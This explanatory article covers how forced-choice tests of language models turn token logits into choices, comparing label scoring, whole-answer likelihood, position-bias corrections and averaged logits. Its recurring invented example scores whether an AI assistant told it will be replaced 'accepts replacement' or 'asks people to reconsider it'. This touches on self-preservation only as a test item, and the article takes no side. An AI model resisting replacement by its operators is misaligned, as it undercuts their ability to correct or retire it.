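# Scoring candidate answers in forced-choice tests of language models: final-token logits and whole-answer likelihood

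## How a forced-choice test turns token probabilities into a choice

A language model is a program that predicts text. In a forced-choice test, the experimenter takes a question and a short list of candidate answers fixed in advance, computes a number for each candidate from the model's outputs, and counts the candidate with the highest number as the model's choice. The formula for this number is called the scoring rule. Researchers use these tests to find out what models know about science, history or law, and what they favour, believe or would do.

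Forced-choice tests are appealing partly because nobody has to judge prose. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the best automatic tools for telling whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. With a fixed list of answers, scoring only requires comparing numbers.

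There is more than one way to score the candidate answers, and the choice of method can change the result. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested a small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, before and after compressing its weights to 4 bits. Each of their 2,000 items pairs a correct answer with a made-up one. For the same model and items, accuracy after compression rose by 9.8 percentage points under a rule that averages over the tokens of each answer's text, but fell by 13.6 points under a rule that compares answer letters.

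### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of words, parts of words and single characters. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) notes that most tokenizers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens. The testing standard it proposes therefore puts a space before each answer letter in the prompt, so that the "A" in the list is the same token as the "A" that the test scores.

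The model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far (the context). Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, the program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the context and repeats.

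The network does not compute the probabilities directly. It first produces a logit for every token, a raw number that can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ in context $c$, and the sum runs over every token $u$ in the vocabulary, then

$$p(v \mid c) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}.$$

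Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives the log-probability:

$$\log p(v \mid c) = z_v - \log \sum_u \exp(z_u).$$

The term after the minus sign is the log-normaliser. It depends on all the logits at that position, including those of tokens the experimenter isn't interested in. Suppose a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and the natural logarithm of 11.11 is 2.41. The most likely token then has a log-probability of 2 − 2.41 = −0.41, which is a probability of about 0.67. Log-probabilities are never above zero. A value of −0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90%, −1 to 37%, and −3 to 5%.

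The same formulas apply to base models, which are trained only to predict text, and to instruction-tuned models, which are base models trained further on instructions and suitable responses. Both output a distribution over next tokens, though they differ a good deal in how they react to a test's wording.

### From one token to a whole answer

A candidate answer usually has several tokens, while the model gives probabilities for one position at a time. The chain rule of probability connects the two. Jurafsky and Martin use the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The probability of the answer "Charles Darwin" is the probability of "Charles" after the question, multiplied by the probability of "Darwin" after the question and "Charles". For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$,

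$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}).$$

The sum in the second line is the sequence log-probability. The chain rule makes no simplifying assumptions, as Serrano (2024) stresses in *A brief introduction to (large) language models*, so the sum is exact. The formula gives the probability that the model's text begins with these tokens. It accounts for whether the text also stops there only if the answer includes the token that marks the end of a text.

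To get these terms, the experimenter feeds the model the fixed answer "Charles Darwin" rather than having the model generate it. At each position, the experimenter reads off the probability of the answer's next token. This is called teacher forcing, after a method for training older networks in which the trainer supplied the correct earlier items in place of the network's own guesses. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher mathematics with three answers per question, uses the term for this kind of scoring.

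Biderman and colleagues, who develop a widely used program for running such tests, the LM Evaluation Harness, spell out the procedure:

1. Join the $n$ tokens of the question and the $m$ tokens of the answer, and drop the answer's last token. The output at that token would predict whatever comes after the answer, which the test does not need.
2. Run the model once over the remaining $n + m - 1$ tokens. The model returns a full row of logits for every position at the same time, and the last $m$ rows are its predictions for the $m$ tokens of the answer.
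3. Convert those rows to log-probabilities, pick out of each row the entry for the token that the answer has there, and add the entries up.

A test with $k$ candidates takes at most $k$ such runs. A one-token candidate needs no extra run, because its log-probability is already in the row that predicts the first token of every other candidate. Tokenizing the question and the answer separately can produce a different sequence from tokenizing them together, possibly one that was rare in the model's training data. The Harness avoids most of this problem by moving any space at the end of the prompt to the start of the answer.

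The offset between positions also makes the phrase "final-token logit" ambiguous. People use it for a logit at the last token of the question, where the row of logits predicts the answer's first token, or its letter if the answers are lettered. They also use it for the logit of the answer's own last token. If the answer has more than one token, that logit comes from a later row, so the two numbers are different.

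Whatever the scoring rule $s$, the last step is the same. The test records the candidate with the highest score:

$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i \, s(a_i).$$

The winning candidate can still have a low probability. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, which runs that ranking of models, gives an example from MMLU, a test with four answers per question in 57 subjects. The model earned the point because it ranked the correct letter highest of the four, although its most probable next token overall was "Zygote". The option mass is the total probability of the listed candidates. If the only two candidates, "A" and "B", have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, the test records A, and the option mass is 0.04. The other 0.96 lies on continuations that are not among the candidates.

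### One question in three formats

The score also depends on what text comes before the answer. Gu and colleagues illustrate two common layouts with a school-science question about the Earth's core, and Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, work with a third as well. With the question slightly reworded, the three look like this:

| Format | Text the model receives | Continuations the rule scores |
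|---|---|---|
| Lettered | What is the Earth's core mostly made of?<br>A. basalt<br>B. iron<br>C. magma<br>D. quartz<br>Answer: | A, B, C, D |
| Cloze | What is the Earth's core mostly made of?<br>Answer: | basalt, iron, magma, quartz |
| Hybrid | What is the Earth's core mostly made of?<br>- basalt<br>- iron<br>- magma<br>- quartz<br>Answer: | basalt, iron, magma, quartz |

In the lettered format, every candidate is a single token in the same position, so the scores are simple to compare. But they are meaningful only if the model connects each answer with the right letter. The cloze format doesn't require that step and looks more like ordinary text. According to Gu and colleagues, it came into use with GPT-3 in 2020, when its developers found that they got much better results from that model by having it complete the answer. However, the model sees each candidate without the others, so an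 answer such as "none of the above" makes no sense. Cloze candidates also differ in length, and each additional token adds a negative term to the sum of log probabilities, so many researchers divide the sum by length.

The hybrid format lists the alternatives in the prompt but still scores the full text of each answer. Biderman and colleagues use the same name for a variant that keeps the answer letters in the prompt, so two results labeled "hybrid" may come from different prompts.

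### Questions with and without an answer key

The question about the Earth's core has a correct answer, iron, so the answer key gives some check on the scoring rule as well as grading the model. If a capable model gets only a quarter of four-choice questions right under some rule, no better than guessing, the rule is suspect. Gu and colleagues used answer keys this way when they ran four variants of cloze scoring on 15 base models and drew on the accuracies to recommend a variant for each of ten tests. A rule that produces nonsense will usually give low scores, but the check can miss a rule that inflates them. Hugging Face's post raises the possibility that comparing only the four letters helps weaker models too much.

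Tests of preference or belief have no list of correct answers to check the model's choices against. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a prompt that describes two states of the world, labels them Option A and Option B, asks which one the model would prefer, and tells it to respond with the letter only. If the model gave "A" a higher probability regardless of which state it labeled, it would appear to prefer whichever state was Option A, whereas on a science test the same habit would lower its score.

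Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, describe accuracy on such questions as undefined and borrow a substitute from economists who survey people about goods with no market price. One of these economists' checks is whether different ways of measuring the same thing agree. For a language model, this means comparing results across prompts, formats and scoring methods.

In their own trial, the models advised a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at a given yearly tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 runs of the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year and the household's income was $75,000. When asked for the highest acceptable tax instead, it gave median answers between $575 and $1,650, even though the household in that question had a higher income. There is no answer key to show which format is right, but the two can hardly both be measuring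 how much the model thinks cleaner water is worth. If they had agreed, the answers would have been coherent, but Alexander and Kling insist that coherent answers aren't necessarily correct.

A forced-choice test also cannot record indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare values in the abstract and allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as replies. These neutral replies made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's replies. A test that scored only two candidate answers and chose the higher-scoring one would have recorded a preference every time.

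### A worked example

An invented item of this kind, small enough to check by hand, makes the scoring rules easier to compare. The question is what an AI assistant does when its operators tell it they will replace it. Answer A is "accepts replacement" and answer B is "asks people to reconsider it". Each word counts as one token to keep the arithmetic short. The format is cloze, so the letters A and B only label the candidates here and do not appear in the prompt.

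| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | accepts, replacement | asks, people, to, reconsider, it |
| Logits | 12, 14 | 10.5, 11, 10, 9.7, 9 |
| Log-normalisers | 13, 17 | 13, 12.5, 10.5, 10.0, 9.2 |
| Log-probabilities | −1.0, −3.0 | −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, −0.3, −0.2 |
| Probabilities (rounded) | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.08, 0.22, 0.61, 0.74, 0.82 |
| Log-probability of the whole answer without the question | −9.0 | −8.0 |

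Each log-probability is the logit minus the log-normaliser at the same position. "Accepts" and "asks" share a log-normaliser of 13 because both are candidates for the position directly after the question. From the second token on, the two answers have different contexts, so their log-normalisers differ. The last row gives the answer prior, which is the probability the model assigns to each text without the question. B has the higher prior, though it is longer.

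With these numbers, some scoring rules select A and others select B. An answer key cannot settle the disagreement, so any argument for a rule has to be based on what the rule measures.

### What to score

One approach is to label each candidate answer with a letter and compare the probabilities of the letters alone. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) defends this approach by arguing that cloze scoring mixes up how likely a text is as the answer with how likely it is as English. Scoring a single token is also common outside knowledge tests. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing applied to models, describes studies that infer a model's traits from token logits, especially those for the first token of the reply.

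Other researchers score the whole answer by its sequence log-probability, because the test is about the answer's wording and a letter only stands in for it. Others do the same but correct the likelihood. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) compares label scores and raw answer probabilities with probabilities adjusted either for length or for how probable each answer was to begin with.

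The remaining approach is to read the answer the model writes. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* scores open models by likelihood but has to use generated text for closed ones, because their probabilities are not accessible. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than a hundred languages, uses likelihoods for base models and written answers for instruction-tuned ones. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason beyond convenience for reading written answers. On a well-known political questionnaire, models gave substantively different answers when the prompt did not force them to pick an option, and their answers changed again when they could reply in open-ended text.

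## The case for scoring a single answer label

Comparing the logits of the answer labels in a lettered test is exact, and it removes most of the influence of an answer's wording. The method can look crude because it never scores the answers themselves.

### Why the log-normaliser drops out

Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the logits of the two labels after a prompt $c$, and let $L$ be the log-normaliser at that position. A log-probability is a logit minus the log-normaliser, so

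$$\log \frac{p(A \mid c)}{p(B \mid c)} = (z_A - L) - (z_B - L) = z_A - z_B.$$

The left-hand side is the log odds of A against B. Both labels are scored at the same position after the same text, so they share one $L$, which cancels, and the difference between the logits exactly equals the log odds. This difference is measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, and a lead of 1 nat makes A about 2.72 times as probable as B. In the three-token vocabulary used earlier, for example, the tokens with logits 2 and 1 have probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.24, a ratio of 2.72 before rounding.

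A logit is meaningful only relative to the other logits at the same position. Adding 5 to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, so a logit of 12 is not high or low in itself. The difference between any two logits also stays the same. Each label's log-probability is its logit minus the same $L$, so ranking the four labels by logit, log-probability or probability gives the same winner.

The difference also gives the probability of A on the condition that the model answers with one of the two labels:

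$$P(A \mid A \text{ or } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(z_A - z_B))}.$$

For a lead of 0.8 nats, this is 0.69.

### What labels avoid

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate defend scoring labels instead of full answer texts, using the example of a question that asks which of several quotations comes from *Macbeth*. The correct line is in archaic English, so a language model may give its text a low probability for reasons unrelated to the question, whereas a letter has no grammar or style that could lower its score.

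They tested this by randomly changing the case of letters in the answer texts in one version and inserting stray spaces in another. The model was Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on program code. Across three tests, cloze accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 percentage points with random case and 10.3 with stray spaces, while accuracy with labels fell by only 1.3 and 0.5 points.

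Labels also have equal length, so their scores need no length correction. The model reads all the alternatives before it answers, so the format suits measuring preferences, which are relations between alternatives.

Scoring labels also takes less computation. A question with $n$ answers takes one run of the model, whereas Robinson and colleagues count $n$ runs for cloze scoring, or $2n$ if the experimenter also corrects for how probable each answer is without the question. An experimenter can use the saved runs to ask the same question with the answers in a different order, which is necessary.

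### Tying a label to its answer

Robinson and colleagues call the skill of connecting a label with its answer "symbol binding", and they show GPT-3 failing at it. Given the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "A", the label for pizza. When they reversed the list, GPT-3 still favoured "A", which was now the label for French beans.

Their measure of the skill is the proportion of plurality agreement. The experimenter asks a question with its answers in every possible order, records which answer the model picks each time, and calculates the share of orders in which it picks its most frequent answer. Four answers have 24 orders. A model that always chooses the label "A" picks each answer in six of them and scores 25%, while a model whose choice doesn't depend on order scores 100%. The measure needs no answer key because it tracks only consistency, so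 a model that picks the same wrong answer every time also scores 100%.

On 100 school-science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Codex and the largest InstructGPT model, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did far better, and GPT-3 did about half as well as those two. Whether labels were worth using depended on this skill. On the full set of 500 questions, GPT-3's accuracy was 41.4% with labels and 57.4% with the best cloze variant, while Codex's was 83.0% with labels and 65.6% with the best cloze variant.

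Those models date from 2022 or earlier. Small models with unusual training can still fail to bind labels to answers, even if newer models have generally learned to do so. *From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh et al., 2026) took Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and trained a separate add-on for each of 150 people on web pages from that person's search history. The training was plain next-word prediction, with no practice in following instructions. On control questions with four answers, the models with add-ons reached 70% to 72% when scored on the text of the answers, with a correction for generic wording, but performed at chance when scored on labels. A chance result under label scoring is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge being tested, until the model has passed some questions whose answers it clearly knows.

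### Favoured letters and favoured positions

Even a model that can bind labels to answers may favour some labels over others. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) examined 20 models on three knowledge tests. In one experiment, they moved every correct answer to the same label. On MMLU, llama-30B scored 53.1% with the answers in their original positions, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D. GPT-3.5-turbo ranged from 60.9% with D to 74.2% with C. If the models had chosen by content alone, their scores would not have changed.

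The bias could come from an option's letter or from its position in the list, and an ordinary prompt can't separate the two because A always comes first. To test this, Zheng and colleagues changed the prompts for GPT-3.5-turbo. They calculated accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, and used the standard deviation of the four figures to measure bias. On MMLU, this was 5.5 points with normal labels and 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that B might come first. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen answer.

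They conclude that most of the bias comes from the letters. The shuffling result supports this better than the removal result, because removing the letters also changed how the model replied. Position still mattered for some models, as llama-30B and falcon-40B kept a marked bias without any letters. Better instructions did not remove the bias either. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order left the figure at 6.1, and asking it to reason step by step lowered it only to 4.5.

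### Separating content from position

The effect is easy to analyze when there are two answers. Suppose the invented question about an AI assistant facing replacement appears twice in the lettered format, once with the answers in each order. "Acceptance" stands for "accepts replacement", and "reconsideration" for "asks people to reconsider it".

| | Acceptance is A, reconsideration is B | Reconsideration is A, acceptance is B |
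|---|---|---|
| Log odds of label A against label B | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Log odds of acceptance against reconsideration | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Recorded choice | acceptance | reconsideration |

The model chooses label A both times, so the recorded choice depends on the order. Let $c$ be the pull of the content towards acceptance, and $b$ the pull of being listed first under the letter A. If the two simply add up, then

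$$b + c = 0.8, \qquad b - c = 0.4,$$

which gives $b = 0.6$ and $c = 0.2$. The experimenter can get $c$ directly by averaging the log odds of acceptance over the two orders: (0.8 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.2. A lead of 0.2 nats corresponds to a probability of 0.55 for acceptance. The model leans that way slightly, and the label and position effect is three times as large. Either order on its own would have suggested a clearer choice than the content supports, with a probability of 0.69 for acceptance in one and 0.60 for reconsideration in the other.

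Averaging probabilities instead of log odds also gives about 0.55, since acceptance has a probability of 0.69 in the first order and 0.40 in the second. With two answers, the same answer always scores higher under both methods, but with more answers the top answer may differ.

Two measurements always fit two unknowns perfectly, so the calculation cannot test whether the effects are additive. It also cannot separate the effect of the letter from that of the position. Printing B above A in two further prompts helps with both problems, because there are then four measurements and only three unknowns (content, letter and position). The extra measurement can be used to check whether the effects are additive.

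### Correcting many questions at once

Running every order gets expensive as the number of answers grows. Zheng and colleagues designed PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", to estimate the bias from a few questions and remove it from the rest. PriDe assumes that the observed probability of a label is proportional to two factors:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{label}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{label}) \times P_{\text{debiased}}(\text{answer under that label}).$$

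The prior is the model's liking for a label, including its place in the list, whatever answer stands there. The other factor is the model's view of the answer. The correction then works as follows:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, say 5%. Run each one several times, moving the answers round by one place each time until every answer has stood once under every label. A question with four answers needs four runs.
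2. For each label, average its log-probability over these runs. Every answer has counted once towards every label's average, so the content adds the same amount to all of them, and any remaining differences come from the prior. Applying the softmax function to the averages gives the prior as a set of probabilities.
3. Average the priors of all the sampled questions to get a single prior for the test.
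4. Run each remaining question once, in its normal order. Divide each label's observed probability by its prior and choose the label with the highest result.

For each sampled question, the method chooses an answer by averaging each answer's probability over the runs. In the worked example, step 2 gives a prior of 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B, which is a log odds of 0.6. Dividing by the prior is the same as subtracting 0.6 from label A's log odds, which fall from 0.8 to 0.2 in the first order. For a test of 1,000 questions with four answers each, a 5% sample takes 200 runs and the remaining questions take 950, for a total of 1,150. Rotating the answers on every question would take 4,000 runs, and trying every order would take 24,000.

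Averaged over the 20 models, PriDe reduced the bias more than the permutation methods when both used a similarly small amount of computation, and accuracy usually rose a little. A prior estimated in one subject also worked in others, though accuracy sometimes fell when the subjects were very different. All this evidence comes from knowledge tests. A test of preferences would need its own prior, and since such tests often have only two answers, running every question in both orders is the better choice. This only doubles the computation, and it does not assume that the bias is the same for every question.

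### Patterns in the example questions

Many tests put a few solved examples before the real question, and these can introduce another bias. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built a test called NonsenseQA to expose it. Each of its 1,000 questions is a string of five to twenty random words, with four answers of one to six random words each, and the correct answer is chosen at random. Since there is nothing to know, accuracy should be about 25%.

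The researchers gave 13 open models five solved examples before each question. In most runs, they moved the correct answer to the same position in every example and test question. When the answers were labeled with letters and the models replied with a letter, every model beat chance. Mean accuracy ranged from 40.3% for Ministral-3-8B to 95.4% for gpt-oss-20b, whose written reasoning explicitly referred to the answers in the examples.

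They then replaced all the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen answer, which a second model matched to the nearest candidate. Mean accuracy on NonsenseQA dropped to between 26.8% and 54.0%. When they tried each change alone, asking for the full text mattered more than replacing the letters with dashes.

The paper reports conflicting results for one important control. Its appendix gives an accuracy of around 25% for all models when the answers stay in their original random order, which would show that the fixed position in the examples caused the whole effect. But its results table gives 34.4% to 99.4% for the same condition. The high scores on meaningless questions are clear evidence of a shortcut, but it is less certain how much of it each element of the prompt explains.

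On five real tests, Nowak and colleagues found that dashes and full text cut the variance of accuracy across answer positions to about a third on average. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten answers per question, the variance barely fell. They describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, but gpt-oss-20b's mean accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 82.7% to 72.3%. With that test's original answer order, the model scored 74.3% with letters and 72.2% with dashes, so it had probably earned much of the lost accuracy by copying a position.

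The models in this study wrote their answers, so the study tests the lettered format rather than the reading of logits. Its remedy can't be used for label scoring, because identical dashes leave no distinct labels to compare. The researchers also say it doesn't correct position bias. An experimenter who keeps the letters can at least spread the correct answers in the examples evenly over the labels, or leave the examples out.

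### The space before the letter

Label scoring also requires choosing which token to score for each letter, because a bare letter and a letter with a leading space are usually different tokens. In Llama 3.1's tokenizer, for example, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. The experimenter can end the prompt with a space and score the bare letter, or end it at the colon of "Answer:" and score the letter with its leading space.

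*Mind the Gap: A Closer Look at Tokenization* (2025), which shares only its main title with the study of values by Mahajan and colleagues, compared the two on 15 models. On MMLU, the letter with its space gave higher accuracy for every model, and the gain was statistically significant for 13. Most gains were small, but they changed which model came first:

| Model | Accuracy with bare letter | Accuracy with space and letter |
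|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% |

The largest gap was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text attributes it to HellaSwag, a test of finishing everyday descriptions, but its results table shows it on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where accuracy rose from 63.3% to 75.0%.

The same study measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighting each by its size. For Llama 3.1 8B, this error fell from 2.58 to 0.50 percentage points with the spaced letter. Calibration got worse for a few models, including Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, whose error rose from 3.91 to 4.87.

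These results complicate the advice of Gu and colleagues to put a space before each listed letter so that the list and the scored answer share a token. If sharing a token mattered most, scoring the bare letter should have given better results whenever the list contained bare letters, but it gave worse ones. With a space added to the list, Llama 3.1 8B reached 63.25% on the spaced letter, slightly below the 63.93% it reached without the added space. This is only one model, but it suggests that a natural continuation of the prompt matters more than a matching token. The spaced letter is the natural continuation because the space and the letter normally stay together in text after a colon.

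The experimenter can also count both tokens. If the prompt ends at the colon, both are possible next tokens at the same position, so their probabilities add:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{“A”}) + p(\text{“ A”})}{p(\text{“B”}) + p(\text{“ B”})} = \log \frac{\exp(z_{\text{“A”}}) + \exp(z_{\text{“ A”}})}{\exp(z_{\text{“B”}}) + \exp(z_{\text{“ B”}})}.$$

The log-normaliser still cancels.

### When the labels are improbable

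The cancellation that makes label scoring exact also discards information. A lead of 0.8 nats may come from probabilities of 0.676 for A and 0.304 for B, or from 0.0138 and 0.0062. The option mass is 0.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second, but the logit difference is the same. Recovering the mass requires the term that dropped out:

$$\log(\text{option mass}) = \log\left(\exp(z_A) + \exp(z_B)\right) - L.$$

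Rescaling the label probabilities to add up to 1, as *A Closer Look at Tokenization* does for its confidence figures, hides their original total in the same way.

A defender of labels can answer that the comparison is valid however little probability the labels hold, because it measures which label is more likely if the model answers with A or B. On a knowledge test, the answer key shows whether that label is correct. But on a preference test, if 98% of the probability lies on openings of a refusal or a request for more detail, a lead of 0.8 nats describes a reply the model would hardly ever give.

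The prompt can raise the probability mass on the answer labels. For instruction-tuned models, *A Closer Look at Tokenization* used a system message that required a single letter and began the model's reply with "Answer:". High mass then shows that the model follows the format, though the letter may still differ from the answer the model would give if it kept writing. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, object to the multiple-choice format more generally, because it tests subjective questions poorly and does not match what people use these models for.

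The measured mass on the labels can be low even when the model is likely to answer with one of them. If the prompt ends at the colon and the experimenter reads only the bare letter, most of the probability may be on the letter with a preceding space. Adding the probabilities of both versions of every label before computing the mass prevents this error.

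## What final-token and averaged logits measure when answers have several tokens

Two label logits are comparable because they share a log-normaliser. Full answers such as "accepts replacement" and "asks people to reconsider it" share one only at the first token. An experimenter who still wants to score answers by their logits has to decide which logits to use. "Mean final-token logits" sounds like a description of such a score, but the phrase has no single established meaning and could refer to any of these:

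| Score | What the experimenter computes |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary mean | The average of all the logits at the last position, one for every token in the vocabulary |
| Last-token logit | The logit of the answer's own last token |
| First-row mean | The average logit of the answer's tokens, with every logit taken from the row directly after the question |
| Teacher-forced mean | The average logit of the answer's tokens, with each logit taken from the row that predicts that token |
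| Item average | Any of these scores, averaged over many questions |

### Adding a constant

Adding the same number $k$ to every logit at one position changes no probability, because the log-normaliser also rises by $k$:

$$\log \sum_u \exp(z_u + k) = k + \log \sum_u \exp(z_u).$$

The model would write exactly the same text as before, but a score made of raw logits changes.

The table gives scores for both answers to the invented question about an AI assistant facing replacement, first using the logits given earlier and then after adding 6 to every logit at B's last position, the one that predicts "it".

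| Score | A | B | Choice | B after adding 6 | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token logit | 14 | 9 | A | 15 | B |
| Last-token log-probability | −3.0 | −0.2 | B | −0.2 | B |
| Teacher-forced mean of logits | 13 | 10.04 | A | 11.24 | A |
| Sum of the same logits | 26 | 50.2 | B | 56.2 | B |

The last-token logit now favors B instead of A, although the model's predictions haven't changed. The teacher-forced mean still favors A, but adding 4 to the logits at each of the four positions that only B has would raise B's mean to 13.24, above A's 13. Even a shift in the first row, which both answers share, affects the comparison, because that row counts for half of A's mean and only a fifth of B's.

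The sum is even more fragile. B has the higher sum because it adds up five positive logits to A's two. Subtracting 10 from every logit at every position reverses the order, leaving A with 6 and B with 0.2.

Ordinary training doesn't fix the overall level of a model's logits. It reduces the negative log-probability of the correct next token, which depends on the logits only through the probabilities. Two models can therefore make the same predictions with logits at quite different levels. Software also routinely shifts logits. *JET* (2026), which scores answer texts under teacher forcing, subtracts the largest logit in each row before exponentiating, to keep the calculation numerically stable. After that step, the most probable token in every row has a logit of 0.

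Some developers restrain the level of the logits. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) describes z-loss, a small penalty on the square of the log-normaliser that is used to train OLMo 2 and several other recent models. It pulls the log-normaliser towards zero, where a logit equals its log-probability. Raw logits should cause less error in such a model, but experimenters have little reason to rely on this when they can subtract the log-normaliser exactly. Gemma 2 instead squeezes every logit into the range from −30 to 30. Raw logits from different models are therefore not on a common scale.

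### Averaging over the vocabulary

A more basic defect of the vocabulary mean is that it does not depend on which token has which logit. In the three-token vocabulary with logits 2, 1 and 0, the mean is 1. If the first and third tokens swap logits, the most probable token changes, but the mean is still 1.

Stollenwerk and colleagues show what the number depends on. The network condenses the context into a list of numbers $h$, the hidden state, and stores another list $e_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, the token's output embedding. The logit of token $i$ is the dot product of the two. Averaging over all $V$ tokens gives

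$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} e_i \cdot h = \mu \cdot h,$$

where $\mu$ is the average output embedding. Now subtract $\mu$ from every embedding, an operation called centring. Every logit in a row falls by the same amount, $\mu \cdot h$, so the probabilities stay as they were, but the vocabulary mean becomes zero in every context and therefore for every answer. This holds for models without bias terms, like those in the study. In a model that also adds a fixed bias to each token's logit, the experimenter has to centre the biases too.

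Stollenwerk and colleagues used centring in practice, applying it after every training step in models of 16 to 221 million parameters to stop the logits from growing out of control. At the best learning rate, the largest model reached a loss of 3.05 with or without centring. A forced-choice test based on the vocabulary mean would give every answer the same score in the centred model, but would find differences between answers in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. The vocabulary mean also stayed negative in models that used z-loss or the squeezing device, and it diverged in ordinary models at high learning rates. It reflects how the developers kept training stable, and no published evaluation appears to use it to choose answers.

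### The wrong row and the wrong token

The phrase "last position" can also lead to an off-by-one error. When the input contains the question and the complete answer, the row of logits at the last position predicts the token after the answer, perhaps a full stop. To score the "it" at the end of answer B, the experimenter needs the row at "reconsider". The logit for "it" in the last row is the score for a second "it", as in "reconsider it it".

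Running several answers at once creates another version of this error. Programs usually add padding tokens to shorter answers so that all inputs have equal length. If the padding comes at the end, the last row for a short answer belongs to a padding token. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid both errors by scoring each answer token from the row of the token before it and excluding padding and everything after the end-of-text marker.

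Even with the correct row of logits and the log-normaliser subtracted, the last token's score is a poor measure of the whole answer, because the answer's earlier tokens often make the last one predictable whatever the question. Suppose the question asks for the capital of France, the candidates are "Paris" and "Buenos Aires", and the tokenizer splits "Buenos Aires" into two tokens. After the question, a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.95 and "Buenos" 0.0001, but once "Buenos" is in the context, it might give "Aires" 0.99. A rule that scores only the last token would compare 0.95 with 0.99 and choose "Buenos Aires".

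The same thing happens in the worked item. B has the higher last-token log-probability, −0.2 against −3.0, because "it" is easy to predict after "asks people to reconsider". It would be about as easy to predict if the question were on an unrelated topic. Directly after the question, "asks" has a probability of 0.08 and "accepts" has 0.37, but the last-token score doesn't include this difference.

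### Averaging over the answer's tokens

The teacher-forced mean at least uses the whole answer. Its weakness becomes visible when each logit is written as a log-probability plus a log-normaliser:

$$\text{mean logit} = \text{mean log-probability} + \text{mean log-normaliser}.$$

A's mean logit is −2.0 + 15 = 13, and B's is −1.0 + 11.04 = 10.04. B's mean log-probability is 1 nat higher, but A's mean log-normaliser is 3.96 higher, so A scores 2.96 higher overall. The log-normaliser decides the result here, even though it can take any value without changing a probability.

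Zhang and colleagues do average logits under teacher forcing, but with a correction. They study which parts of a network raise or lower the score of a desired response relative to a competing one. One of their tests is ConFiQA, in which a text supplied with the question conflicts with what the model learned in training. They score a fixed response there by its mean token-logit margin:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left[z_t(a_t) - \max_{v \neq a_t} z_t(v)\right].$$

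Here $z_t(a_t)$ is the logit of the answer's token at position $t$, and the second term is the highest logit of any other token at that position. Both come from the same row, so a constant added to every logit in the row cancels. The difference in brackets is the log odds of the answer's token against the most probable alternative, and is positive whenever the answer's token is the most probable one. In the worked item, "it" has a probability of 0.82, so no other token can have more than 0.18, and the margin is at least 1.5 nats.

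This fixes the problem with constants, but easily predicted tokens still raise an answer's average. Zhang and colleagues use mean log-probability for some of the measurement and training on two other tasks. On all three tasks, they judge the final result by text the model writes, not by the margin alone.

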